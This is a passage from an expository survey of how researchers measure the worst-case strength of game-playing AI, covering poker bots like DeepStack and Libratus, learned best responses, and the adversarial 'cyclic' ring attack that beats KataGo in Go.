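Two programs beat professionals at no-limit hold'em soon afterwards. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes one that solves the next part of the game from the current position each time it has to act, rather than working out a complete strategy in advance. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of everything beyond that part. Because it responds to the opponent's actual bet, it does not need to round unfamiliar bet sizes.

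The exploitability of DeepStack's method is provably less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the largest error in the estimates, T is the number of rounds of calculation for each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Its designers can therefore bring the method as close to an equilibrium as they like by reducing ε and increasing T. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes for its own moves. The proof does not cover this shortcut, so the program's exploitability in practice has to be tested by experiment.

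In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won 492 mbb/h. Moravčík and colleagues also used a method that corrects for luck in the cards dealt and in the program's random choices. This cut the standard deviation by 85% and gave an estimate of 486 ± 40 mbb/h. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of the eleven lost an estimated 70 ± 119 mbb/h.

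Moravčík and colleagues did not treat these results as evidence of low exploitability. They point out that Slumbot and Act1 were statistically indistinguishable in matches against each other but had very different results against local best response. They therefore ran local best response with four sets of betting options against DeepStack, and local best response lost between 383 and 775 mbb/h.

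Full Cards and DeepStack both beat local best response when it had few bet sizes to choose from, but only DeepStack also beat it when it had 56 options. DeepStack therefore seems not to have the weakness that made Full Cards lose. Its exploitability is still unknown. Moravčík and colleagues say that their tests do not prove it flawless, and a better search than local best response might still find a weakness.

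The second program, Libratus, played a harder match. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game. In January 2017, Libratus played four professionals who specialized in it. It won by 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands and beat each of them individually. The players shared $120,000 according to their results, on top of a guaranteed fee, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses throughout the 20-day match.

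Libratus changed its strategy during the match. Each night it computed new responses to about three of the professionals' bet sizes, chosen by how often they had been used and how far they were from the sizes it had prepared for. This was sensible, but it means the match did not test exploitability, which is how much a determined opponent could win from an unchanging program.

Brown and Sandholm calculated exact exploitability only in smaller versions of poker, with two or three rounds of betting, where they compared ways of solving the rest of a hand during play. The "unsafe" method assumes that the opponent has played as the program's prepared strategy predicts. The "safe" method is designed so that the opponent gains nothing by playing differently.

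| Method | Small two-round game (mbb/h) | Large two-round game (mbb/h) | Three-round game (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solving during play | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The unsafe method was the best in one game and by far the worst in another. Match results had not shown this danger. Before Libratus, programs using the unsafe method had beaten those using the safe one, so developers had not used the safe method in practice. In another experiment, rounding an unfamiliar bet to a familiar size gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/h, and solving the game again after the bet reduced this to 119 mbb/h.

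Brown and Sandholm also say that dropping the actions a strategy rarely takes generally helps against opponents who do not adapt, but it makes the program more predictable and therefore more exploitable. When they dropped these actions from Libratus's prepared strategy, its result against Baby Tartanian8 went from −8 ± 15 to +18 ± 21 mbb/h, though the error margins overlap. The full version of Libratus, which did not drop rare actions in the last two rounds, beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/h.

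### Recent work with exact and learned best responses

Researchers can now calculate exploitability exactly for more games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that calculate it in five games with hidden information, including a form of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex. The games have millions of distinct decision situations, and each calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

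Rudolph and colleagues measured the results of about 7,000 training runs. Methods designed specifically to reach an equilibrium did no better than well-tuned general-purpose learning methods, which researchers had widely considered unsuitable for these games. They suggest that earlier studies may have missed this partly because they compared programs through matches. Programs can beat one another in a cycle, which makes match results hard to interpret and methods harder to tune properly.

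Many researchers still use Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Its equilibrium is easy to compute, and *StratFormer* (2026) gets within a millionth of zero exploitability. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the most exploitable strategy in the game loses about 6.1 chips a hand, and the best responses to a set of badly flawed opponents win between 0.7 and 3.5. Figures like these show the most any player can win from a given opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) scores its program by the share of that maximum it wins, which makes results against very weak and fairly strong opponents comparable.

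Rudolph and colleagues object to relying on games this small because success in Leduc hold'em means learning nearly exact probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, a program has to play well in situations it has never encountered.

For games that are too large for exact calculation, researchers can train a neural network to act as the best response, as Timbers and colleagues did for Go and chess. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this method on a three-player version of liar's poker, a bluffing game. The trained exploiters won about 1.0 units a round against an early version of the program, after 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against later versions. The program probably became harder to exploit, but these figures are also lower bounds, and part of the drop could be due to remaining weaknesses that were harder for the exploiters to learn. Because the game has three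 players, the theory that links low exploitability to a guaranteed result in two-player zero-sum games does not apply.

Better exploiters can also raise earlier estimates of exploitability in poker. Local best response assumes that betting stops after its next action. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) replaced this assumption with a search several actions deep and an estimate of the value of the rest of the game, like the one in DeepStack. The resulting exploiter won more than local best response in poker, and it won significantly more from Slumbot than a learned best response did.

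Slumbot nevertheless remains a standard opponent for new programs. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) used a single graphics processor to train a no-limit program that plays about as well as the latest version of Slumbot. The match result puts no upper limit on how much a perfect opponent could win from the new program.

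## Go programs that beat professionals and lose to weak exploiters

Researchers can calculate a best response in limit hold'em, but Go has far too many positions for that. Wang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to beat KataGo. The network's results against KataGo give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The idea came from a board position that Michael Dennis, a member of the team, had built to confuse KataGo. Their paper shows a position of this kind that a beginner could win as Black. Black has several groups of stones and only needs to join two of them whenever White plays between them. Once they are all joined, Black captures a large white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. KataGo might never reach such a position in a real game, so the team wanted to know whether an opponent playing ordinary legal moves could steer it into a position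 it misjudges.

### The rules that matter for the attack

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and takes it off the board.

*Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) describes a group as stones that belong together without necessarily being directly connected. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. To be alive, it usually needs two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside the group. The opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone played into either one would have no liberties.

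A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes may still survive by capturing some of the stones around it. If those stones don't have two eyes either, each side tries to fill the other's liberties first, and the side with more liberties usually wins this race.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. A player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the number of empty points they surround. In these experiments White also received 6.5 points to compensate for Black moving first. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead (certain to be captured if play continued) and remove them before counting, but programs need an automatic rule for this.

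### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker can run a copy of KataGo, give it any position and read its network's output, but cannot see the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has at least this much access. During the game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and KataGo does not learn from its losses.

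The team adapted AlphaZero's training method so that the exploiter played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The exploiter learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The team also changed the search. In ordinary search, the program follows the most promising continuation from each position x. On its own turn, it picks the move c with the highest value of

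V(c) + α · p(c) · √(n(x) − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions examined after c, p(c) is the probability the network gives to c, n is the number of positions examined from a given point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours likely moves that the search has rarely tried.

A self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies. An exploiter should not do this, because KataGo plays differently from it. The modified search therefore uses the formula only on the exploiter's turns. On KataGo's turns, it draws a reply at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's network.

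This method predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. A more accurate version runs a complete KataGo search each time it needs a reply. That multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits, so the team used the faster version for training and for its main results.

The exploiter uses a small network that needs about 1/48 as much arithmetic to evaluate a position as the KataGo network it attacked. Training started from random weights, partly because the attacker has no access to KataGo's weights and partly to encourage exploration of unusual strategies.

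An exploiter that starts as a random network loses almost every game to KataGo, which makes it hard to learn how to win. Its network also learned to predict details such as which player would own each point at the end, so it could learn from lost games. It trained against gradually stronger victims. The longer of the two main training runs began with a very early KataGo network and moved through ten later ones, all playing without search. It then faced the final network with search increasing from 2 visits a move to 131,072. The exploiter moved on when it won more than half of its games, or three quarters once the victims were searching.

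Wang and colleagues did not count every win over KataGo as a successful attack, because someone could beat it by training a similar program for longer, which would reveal little about its weaknesses. They tracked how much computing the exploiter used and looked for non-transitivity, meaning that the exploiter beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats.

### Getting KataGo to pass too early

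The team first trained an exploiter against KataGo without search. The training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. The exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games.

The exploiter takes one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board. The exploiter then puts a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo appears to have a huge lead and also passes, which ends the game.

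The result depends on the automatic scoring rule, Tromp-Taylor, which removes only stones that are certain to be dead even if their opponent never plays another move. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour.

Suppose Black has a corner of 60 points. On the rest of the board, White has 40 stones, Black has 11 scattered stones and 250 points are empty. Human players would remove the 11 stones, giving White 301 points and Black 60. Under the automatic rule, the 11 stones stay. If every empty area outside the corner touches both colours, none of the 250 points count, and Black wins by 71 points to 46.5, including White's bonus.

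KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network gave it a winning chance of more than 99.5% and predicted a lead of 134.5 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

The first version of the paper, in 2022, described only this exploit. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted it was a real weakness, because people don't score their games this way. But KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained on this rule at least as often as on any other. The team had also turned off the settings that make KataGo pass more like a human. Exploitability is always measured under a particular set of rules, so the result is valid for the rules KataGo was playing under, but it does not show that a person could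 beat KataGo in an ordinary game.

The exploit also works only when KataGo does very little search. The exploiter won 15% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits. Using the more accurate model of KataGo's replies raised its win rate to 88%, but this fell to 8% at 16 visits and to zero at 32. Without search, KataGo's network was also weak against simpler opponents. An older version of the network, about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to a player that placed its stones at random.

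Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had legal moves outside its own completely safe territory. The passing exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. However, the patch created a new weakness in positions called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones. Both players should leave such an area alone, but the patched KataGo had to move anyway. Another exploiter learned to set up these positions, and it consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

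### The cyclic attack

The team repeated its training against the patched KataGo, and the exploiter took much longer to succeed. In the discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave says the team considered cancelling the run but let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the exploiter's win rate rose sharply. Before the project, about half of the people who commented on it had told him he was very unlikely to find an exploit, while most of the others had said exploits obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating one.

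In sampled games, after about 220 million training steps, the exploiter was beating the latest KataGo network when it played without search. It did this by surrounding a large KataGo group and leaving it short of liberties. From about 270 million steps it mostly aimed for a ring-shaped group, but it struggled against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million steps.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, ranked 6 dan (a strong amateur grade), analysed a typical game for the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The exploiter played White. Its opening moves were poor, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The rest of the game went as follows:

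1. At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The space inside it was a two-by-two square, which is too small to make two eyes, so by normal standards the group was dead. White's other stones mostly stayed near the edge, so Black took control of the centre.
2. Black surrounded the small group with a chain of stones that eventually joined up with itself and formed a ring.
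3. From move 74, White slowly surrounded the ring from outside. This took more than a hundred moves, and Black often played elsewhere.
4. At move 189, White made a move after which Black could no longer save the ring. Until then, Black could have saved it with a simple move and won by a wide margin.

The ring was vulnerable because white stones lay both inside and outside it. Black had not given it two eyes and did not capture any of the surrounding white stones in time. Wang and colleagues say that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

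KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the ring can no longer be saved. In some games it swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat. The exploiter's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

The exploiter sometimes fails to finish the attack. Pelrine studied ten games that the exploiter lost, and in every one it had created a ring or something very close to one. In four of them it could have captured the ring but waited too long, sometimes because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the white stones around the ring. KataGo's moves there were also consistent with ordinary safe play by a program that is far ahead, so these wins do not show that it had detected the danger.

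### Win rates and cost

The table gives results for the final exploiter, which used 600 visits per move throughout. The last column assumes that a win counts as 1 and that the players take Black equally often, so the game value is 0.5 and exploitability is at most 0.5.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Exploiter's wins | Win rate | Estimated lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
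| No search | patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 0.46 |
| 4,096 | original | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | original | 41 of 50 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | original | 36 of 50 | 72% | 0.22 |

The exploiter did slightly better against the original KataGo than against the patched version it had trained on, so it was not relying on a side effect of the patch. At 4,096 visits, far more than needed to beat the best human players, KataGo is nearly as exploitable as a program can be.

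The win rates in the last two rows are less precise. With 36 wins in 50 games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, so the drop between one million and ten million visits could be due to chance. The drop from 97% to 72% is too large to be chance. More search clearly makes KataGo harder to beat, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

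Pelrine tested how much search KataGo would need to avoid the mistakes. For each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, Pelrine found the last position in which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions. The team also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and KataGo did not find a winning move in any of them with a billion visits.

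Search with unlimited visits would eventually play perfectly, but the network guides a real search. If the network rates the ring as safe, most visits go to continuations in which nobody attacks it. The exploiter also learned to set traps further ahead. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in an older exploiter's wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before it in the final exploiter's wins against KataGo with ten million visits.

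The exploiter's win rate was highest with between 128 and 600 visits, and more search did not help it. This suggests that its success depends more on the kind of position it creates than on looking far ahead.

Training the exploiter took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. KataGo took at least 15,881 days, so the exploiter used at most about 14% as much computing. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The exploiter played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million. Most of its computing went to the final stages of training, when KataGo had to search heavily in each game.

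The attack therefore took much less computing power than training KataGo, but more than most Go players had at home. This may help explain why no one is known to have used the exploit earlier, even though KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals studied with it.

### Novices beat the exploiter, and an expert copied it

The cyclic exploiter's results against people show that it beats KataGo by exploiting KataGo's weaknesses, not by being a stronger Go player. Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. He beat the passing exploiter by more than 250 points with either colour, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The team also let the public play the cyclic exploiter on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu.

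The exploiter's search still predicted that its human opponents would reply like KataGo, so these games were an imperfect test. A better model of human play would probably have made little difference, since the exploits transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo. For example, the final exploiter usually beat strong KataGo networks playing without search but often lost to the very early network that its curriculum started with. When that early network is ahead, it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happen to save its groups.

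Pelrine showed that the method does not depend on the exploiter's network or its search. He studied the exploiter's games, then played without a computer's help. His strategy was to:

1. place a small group where KataGo would surround it
2. surround the resulting ring from outside
3. make the capture certain before KataGo defended
4. take enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

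He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program then available on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, with 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and then nine stones, and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine, while Shin Jinseo received two stones in his match with KataGo. General strength cannot explain Pelrine's results, since no one is nine stones stronger than a top program.

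The human games also show that beating KataGo this way does not require querying its network during a game. The exploiter program could do so as often as it liked, but Pelrine could not. He needed only to know that KataGo misjudges rings. However, he learned this from a program that had made heavy use of such queries, so his games do not show that a person could have discovered the weakness alone.

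### Transfer to other programs and what Elo makes of it

Wang and colleagues also tested the exploiter against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. Both programs used enough search to beat KataGo at 128 visits most of the time. The exploiter won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It won these games by capturing rings, although its search modeled its opponents as KataGo.

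These win rates look small, but a novice should not win any games against such programs. Gleave and colleagues estimate that the best players in the world would struggle to win even 1%. The Elo formula, which turns an expected score into a rating difference, shows how strange the results are. If the exploiter scores s against an opponent, its implied rating is

R(exploiter) = R(opponent) + 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

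A score of 8/132 puts the exploiter 476 points below Leela Zero, and a score of 5/142 puts it 575 points below ELF OpenGo.

To place the second figure on a human scale, we need a rating for ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues assume that an early version would score at least 90% against the best human player, who was rated 3,845 at the time. This puts it about 400 points higher, at 4,245. The final version was about 150 points stronger, at 4,395. The exploiter's implied rating is then

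4,395 − 575 = 3,820,

which is just 25 points below the best human. By the same formula, it would score 46% against that player.

The estimate is rough. With only five wins, the exploiter's true score could be between about 1% and 8%, which would give a rating between about 3,620 and 3,970. ELF OpenGo's rating is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumed score of 90%. But even if ELF OpenGo were only as strong as the best human, the exploiter's rating would be about 3,270. Tony Wang made a similar calculation in an online discussion and found that the exploiter would rank in the world's top 250.

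These figures are all implausible for a 17 kyu player. GNU Go, an older program ranked 10 to 11 kyu on KGS, is 2,068 points below Lee Sedol according to Wang and colleagues. The formula gives it one win in about 148,000 games against him. The exploiter ranks lower than GNU Go but won one game in 28 against a program stronger than Lee, so no single rating can describe both its rank and its win rate.

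The low win rates probably understate how vulnerable the other programs are. Wu, KataGo's creator, notes that the exploiter trained only against KataGo, and expects that one trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would beat that program consistently. He also tested the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third independent program, MiniGo, by hand and found that all three badly misjudged positions with rings. Other players have since used the cyclic attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong program from the Chinese company Tencent.

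The exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained against a copy of AlphaZero won 90% of its games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Gleave thinks this exploiter did not win by capturing a large ring, because a final position in an early version of their paper does not look like the result of such a capture. A commenter replied that the description sounded similar to the passing exploit. The published details are too limited to determine which exploit it used.

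### Wu's explanation: counting the same liberties twice

Wu had known for some years that Go programs often misjudge large rings. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he describes the exploiter as the first program to play for such positions deliberately. The new finding was that an opponent could produce them in almost every game.

His explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in layers. In each layer, the calculation for a given point mostly uses information from that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about distant points has to travel from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

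A network could count a group's liberties by passing partial totals along its stones. A stone that receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own would pass 4 to the west. This works on a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, because the messages stop at the ends of the branches and each stone can add up the totals arriving from different directions without counting anything twice.

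On a ring, the messages never reach an end. Take a ring of 20 stones with six liberties in all, each next to a single stone. After 40 steps, a message travelling clockwise has gone round twice and counted 12 liberties. So has one travelling anticlockwise. Adding the two gives 24 liberties instead of six, so a group in serious danger looks very safe. (The numbers are only an illustration, and a trained network's calculation would be less tidy.)

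Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a procedure to explore a network of points and forget to record which ones it has visited. The procedure works if the network has no loops, but otherwise it can revisit the same points forever. Keeping a record takes extra memory, and Wu argues that training puts little pressure on a neural network to learn this more complicated method when the simple one nearly always works. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and the network can recognise them within a few layers.

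Wu said in 2023 that he was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. Several kinds of evidence support it:

- **Edited positions.** Wu changed positions that KataGo misjudged so that the ring was broken but the group inside was still surrounded. KataGo's mistake consistently went away. It made the mistake whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside.
- **Single stones.** Wang and colleagues found that changing the colour of one stone in a ring could dramatically change KataGo's evaluation, even when the edit did not affect the best move or which groups were alive.
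- **Board size.** The exploiter built rings and won with them only on boards of at least 12 by 12. This fits Wu's claim that small rings cause no trouble, although a small board also leaves less room to surround a ring from outside.
- **Training data.** When the KataGo project began some of its training games from positions with rings, the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. This suggests that it had previously seen too few of them.

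Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its internal activity on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. Each channel in the network is a grid of numbers, one for each point on the board. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. A later network that had trained on rings differed from the original in the same channels. These channels showed nothing unusual when the researchers compared two positions in which the ring was broken.

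These experiments show that the network responds to the ring itself, but not that it is counting liberties. The two networks already differed noticeably from about layer 16, so the channels in layer 26 may reflect an earlier error. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, leaves open how the network counts liberties and whether this explains the attack.

The simplest version of the theory has a difficulty, because KataGo's network does not have to work out every liberty count for itself. Ordinary code calculates liberty counts for chains and includes them in the network's input, because earlier Go programs sometimes overlooked that a large group could be captured. If Wu is right, the error probably concerns a broader judgement, such as how many liberties the group would have in a long fight, or whether it has enough eyes.

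In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a related problem with eyes. Players often decide whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the player to fill it. This rule fails for rings. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group with two apparently false eyes is alive because it connects to itself all the way round. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it quickly when someone explains it. Wu says no one is entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

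### Is self-play to blame?

Some researchers who study games between several learning programs were unsurprised by the attack because they consider it well known that simple self-play can produce exploitable strategies. They see the ring as one example of a more general failure, and think a determined exploiter would have found another weakness if KataGo had judged rings correctly.

Self-play can leave a weakness in place because both players share it. KataGo can learn that a ring is in danger only by playing games in which one is captured. But its opponent is a copy that also evaluates rings as safe, so it is unlikely to spend a hundred moves surrounding one. Both copies can improve for millions of games without ever testing that evaluation.

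Wu's theory and the self-play objection are compatible, since the theory explains why a convolutional network would make this particular mistake and the objection explains why training did not correct it. A commenter in the same discussion as Wu suggested how the two could combine. A network might be unable to learn a general rule for rings but able to learn to avoid them in one corner of the board. An exploiter would then move its attack to another corner. If the network forgot how to defend the first corner while learning to defend the second, the cycle could continue indefinitely.

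If convolution were the main cause of the weakness, a network that can compare distant points directly should do much better. Gleave says the team tried convolutions that cover a larger area in each layer, and the problem did not improve. But the team trained these networks on games from KataGo's earlier self-play, so they too had few chances to learn about rings. Tseng and colleagues later trained a transformer, which uses no convolutions, by self-play, and it also lost to cyclic attacks. This is strong evidence that convolution is not necessary for the weakness, though it may still make it worse.

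The exploiter also uses a convolutional network, much smaller than KataGo's, yet in the games it won, it estimated who was winning more reliably than KataGo did. It had trained on a million games in which rings were common and had seen how they ended. This suggests that a convolutional network can learn to judge at least some rings if it sees enough of them. However, the exploiter only had to handle the types of ring that it built itself, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes misjudged those too.

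## How hard a weakness is to find as a measure of worst-case strength

Exploitability distinguishes poker programs by degree, because a small weakness loses a few chips and a large one loses many. It hardly distinguishes Go or chess programs, so researchers who compare the worst-case strength of these programs also ask how much computing, search or skill an opponent needs to find a weakness.

### All-or-nothing exploitability

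If a Go program always makes the same move in the same position, the same moves by its opponent always lead to the same result, because Go has no dice or hidden cards. White's 6.5 points of compensation rule out draws, so perfect play must win for one colour, although nobody has proved which. When the program has the losing colour, a perfect opponent beats it. When it has the winning colour, either nobody can beat it or at least one sequence of moves does, and a best response plays such a sequence every time.

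On the scale used earlier for KataGo, where a win counts as 1 and the game value is 0.5, the program's worst-case score is 0.5 if it has no losing line and 0 if it has one, so its exploitability is either 0 or 0.5. A champion with a single losing line has the same exploitability, 0.5, as a program that resigns on its first move. Chess allows draws, so if perfect play leads to one, as most experts believe, the exploitability of a predictable chess program is 0, 0.25 or 0.5.

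Strong programs do not always repeat their moves, so their exploitability can fall between 0 and 0.5, but it is useful only for comparing programs that are already close to perfect. As a rough model, suppose a program with the winning colour has to make 120 moves against a perfect opponent, with a 1% chance of a losing mistake on each. It wins with probability 0.99^120, or about 30%. Since it also loses every game with the other colour, its average score is 0.15 and its exploitability is 0.35. An error rate of 0.1% would reduce its exploitability to about 0.06. With an error rate of 5%, it would score almost the same as a program that resigns every game.

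### Strong play and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp

Perfect play is another possible standard. Kong and colleagues contrast it with superhuman play, which they define as results above strong practical baselines or human level. Their Connect Four program made at least one mistake in every game against itself, usually in the first few moves. On 56 positions reached by random moves, it chose an optimal move only 59% of the time. Some of these mistakes may have been harmless, because the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one.

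Kong and colleagues also used Chomp, a game in which every position is either won or lost for the player to move. Two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board, and each choice removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. From a won position, a move is correct if it leaves the opponent in a lost position.

On a square board, the first player has a simple way to win. They take the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answer each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program made a correct move whenever one existed. Boards one square longer on one side lack this symmetry. The program found a correct move 61% of the time on the 9×10 board and 47% of the time on the 10×11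 board, and its opening move was wrong in all 60 games on each.

The training games cause part of the problem. In 117 of the 814 Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move, that player won anyway because its opponent, the same program, failed to take advantage. The network then trains on results that contradict the true value of these positions.

Kong and colleagues next added a training signal that pushed the network towards the solver's moves. The new program played all 60 of its games on the 10×11 Chomp board without a mistake, and 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. In Connect Four it improved from 79% to 85% but still had no perfect game. The 10×11 Chomp program still made mistakes in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Its 60 games were all against itself, so an opponent that moves differently might lead it into positions it misplays.

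Perfect play is therefore too strict a standard for ranking strong programs, because the best Go programs and a beginner's first attempt at writing one both fall short of it. Kong and colleagues' main experiments include no games against people, so they measure the distance between strong play and perfect play but provide little evidence about how either compares with human play.

### Learned best responses

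Two programs with the same exploitability can differ greatly in how hard they are to exploit. Timbers and colleagues show this with two strategies for Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game. One always folds, and loses 1 chip a hand to its best response. The other comes from seven iterations of the algorithm that produced Cepheus, and loses 1.01. It is obvious how to beat a player who always folds, and an exploiter that had to learn from play found the second strategy harder to beat.

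Their exploiter extends local best response, the poker test described earlier, to other games. Once the victim's strategy is fixed, the victim is just part of the environment, and a learning program can treat the game as a problem for one player. At each decision the exploiter proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a possible set of hidden cards for the victim, using the exact probabilities that the victim's strategy implies. In Go there is nothing to draw.
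2. It searches forward from there, choosing its own moves with the AlphaZero formula and the victim's moves with the victim's own strategy.
3. When it reaches a new position, its network estimates the value. Local best response assumes at this point that the betting stops.
4. After many repetitions, it plays one of the moves it searched most, and its network later trains on the result.

The victim's real strategy can be slow to consult, so the exploiter may use an approximation of it. This makes the exploiter weaker, but its winnings against the victim are still a lower bound on exploitability.

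Timbers and colleagues checked the method against players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. In seven small games, it won between 95% and 99.9% of the maximum from strategies close to equilibrium. Against a player who acts at random in limit hold'em, it won 7,960 mbb/h out of a possible 8,800, while local best response won 5,690. Against a reconstruction of the no-limit program Slumbot, it won only 1,259 mbb/h. Local best response, a more specialised test, had won 4,020 from the original, which suggests that a general method can miss most of a weakness that a specialised one finds.

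They then trained exploiters against two AlphaZero-style Go programs. One program's network learned to predict the final result of each game, and the other's learned from estimates of the position 25 moves later. The second program was clearly stronger, winning about 77% of games against the first, a gap of 207 Elo points. It also looked easier to exploit, since an exploiter won about 40% of games against it and about 20% against the weaker program. A developer who chose between the two by head-to-head results would have picked the one that lost more often to an exploiter.

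Then Timbers and colleagues changed the training schedule. The exploiter started against AlphaZero with one simulation per move (a simulation is roughly one visit) and moved up in steps to 800. This raised its win rate to around 90%, or 65% against AlphaZero with its full search. The victims had not changed, so the earlier figures of 20% and 40% partly reflected how the exploiters had trained. Win rates can be compared between victims only if the attempts to exploit them were equally serious.

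### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues turned the difficulty of exploiting a program into three definitions, which they call human robustness, training-compute robustness and inference-compute robustness.

Human robustness is defined using a hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game and may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer can never find a moment at which that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better.

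The observer chooses the moment because the person could not be expected to know when the program is about to fail. But the person is not told how the game went and has to find the right move unaided. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that work by luck. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but happens to defeat the ring attack, and they would lose this protection as they improved.

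Every Go program that Tseng and colleagues tested fails this definition. To stop a ring attack, a person only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring, which Tseng and colleagues say amateurs can do virtually every time.

Training-compute robustness is a price. For a strategy a and a probability p,

C_p(a) = the least computing needed to train an exploiter that wins at least a share 1 − p of its games against a,

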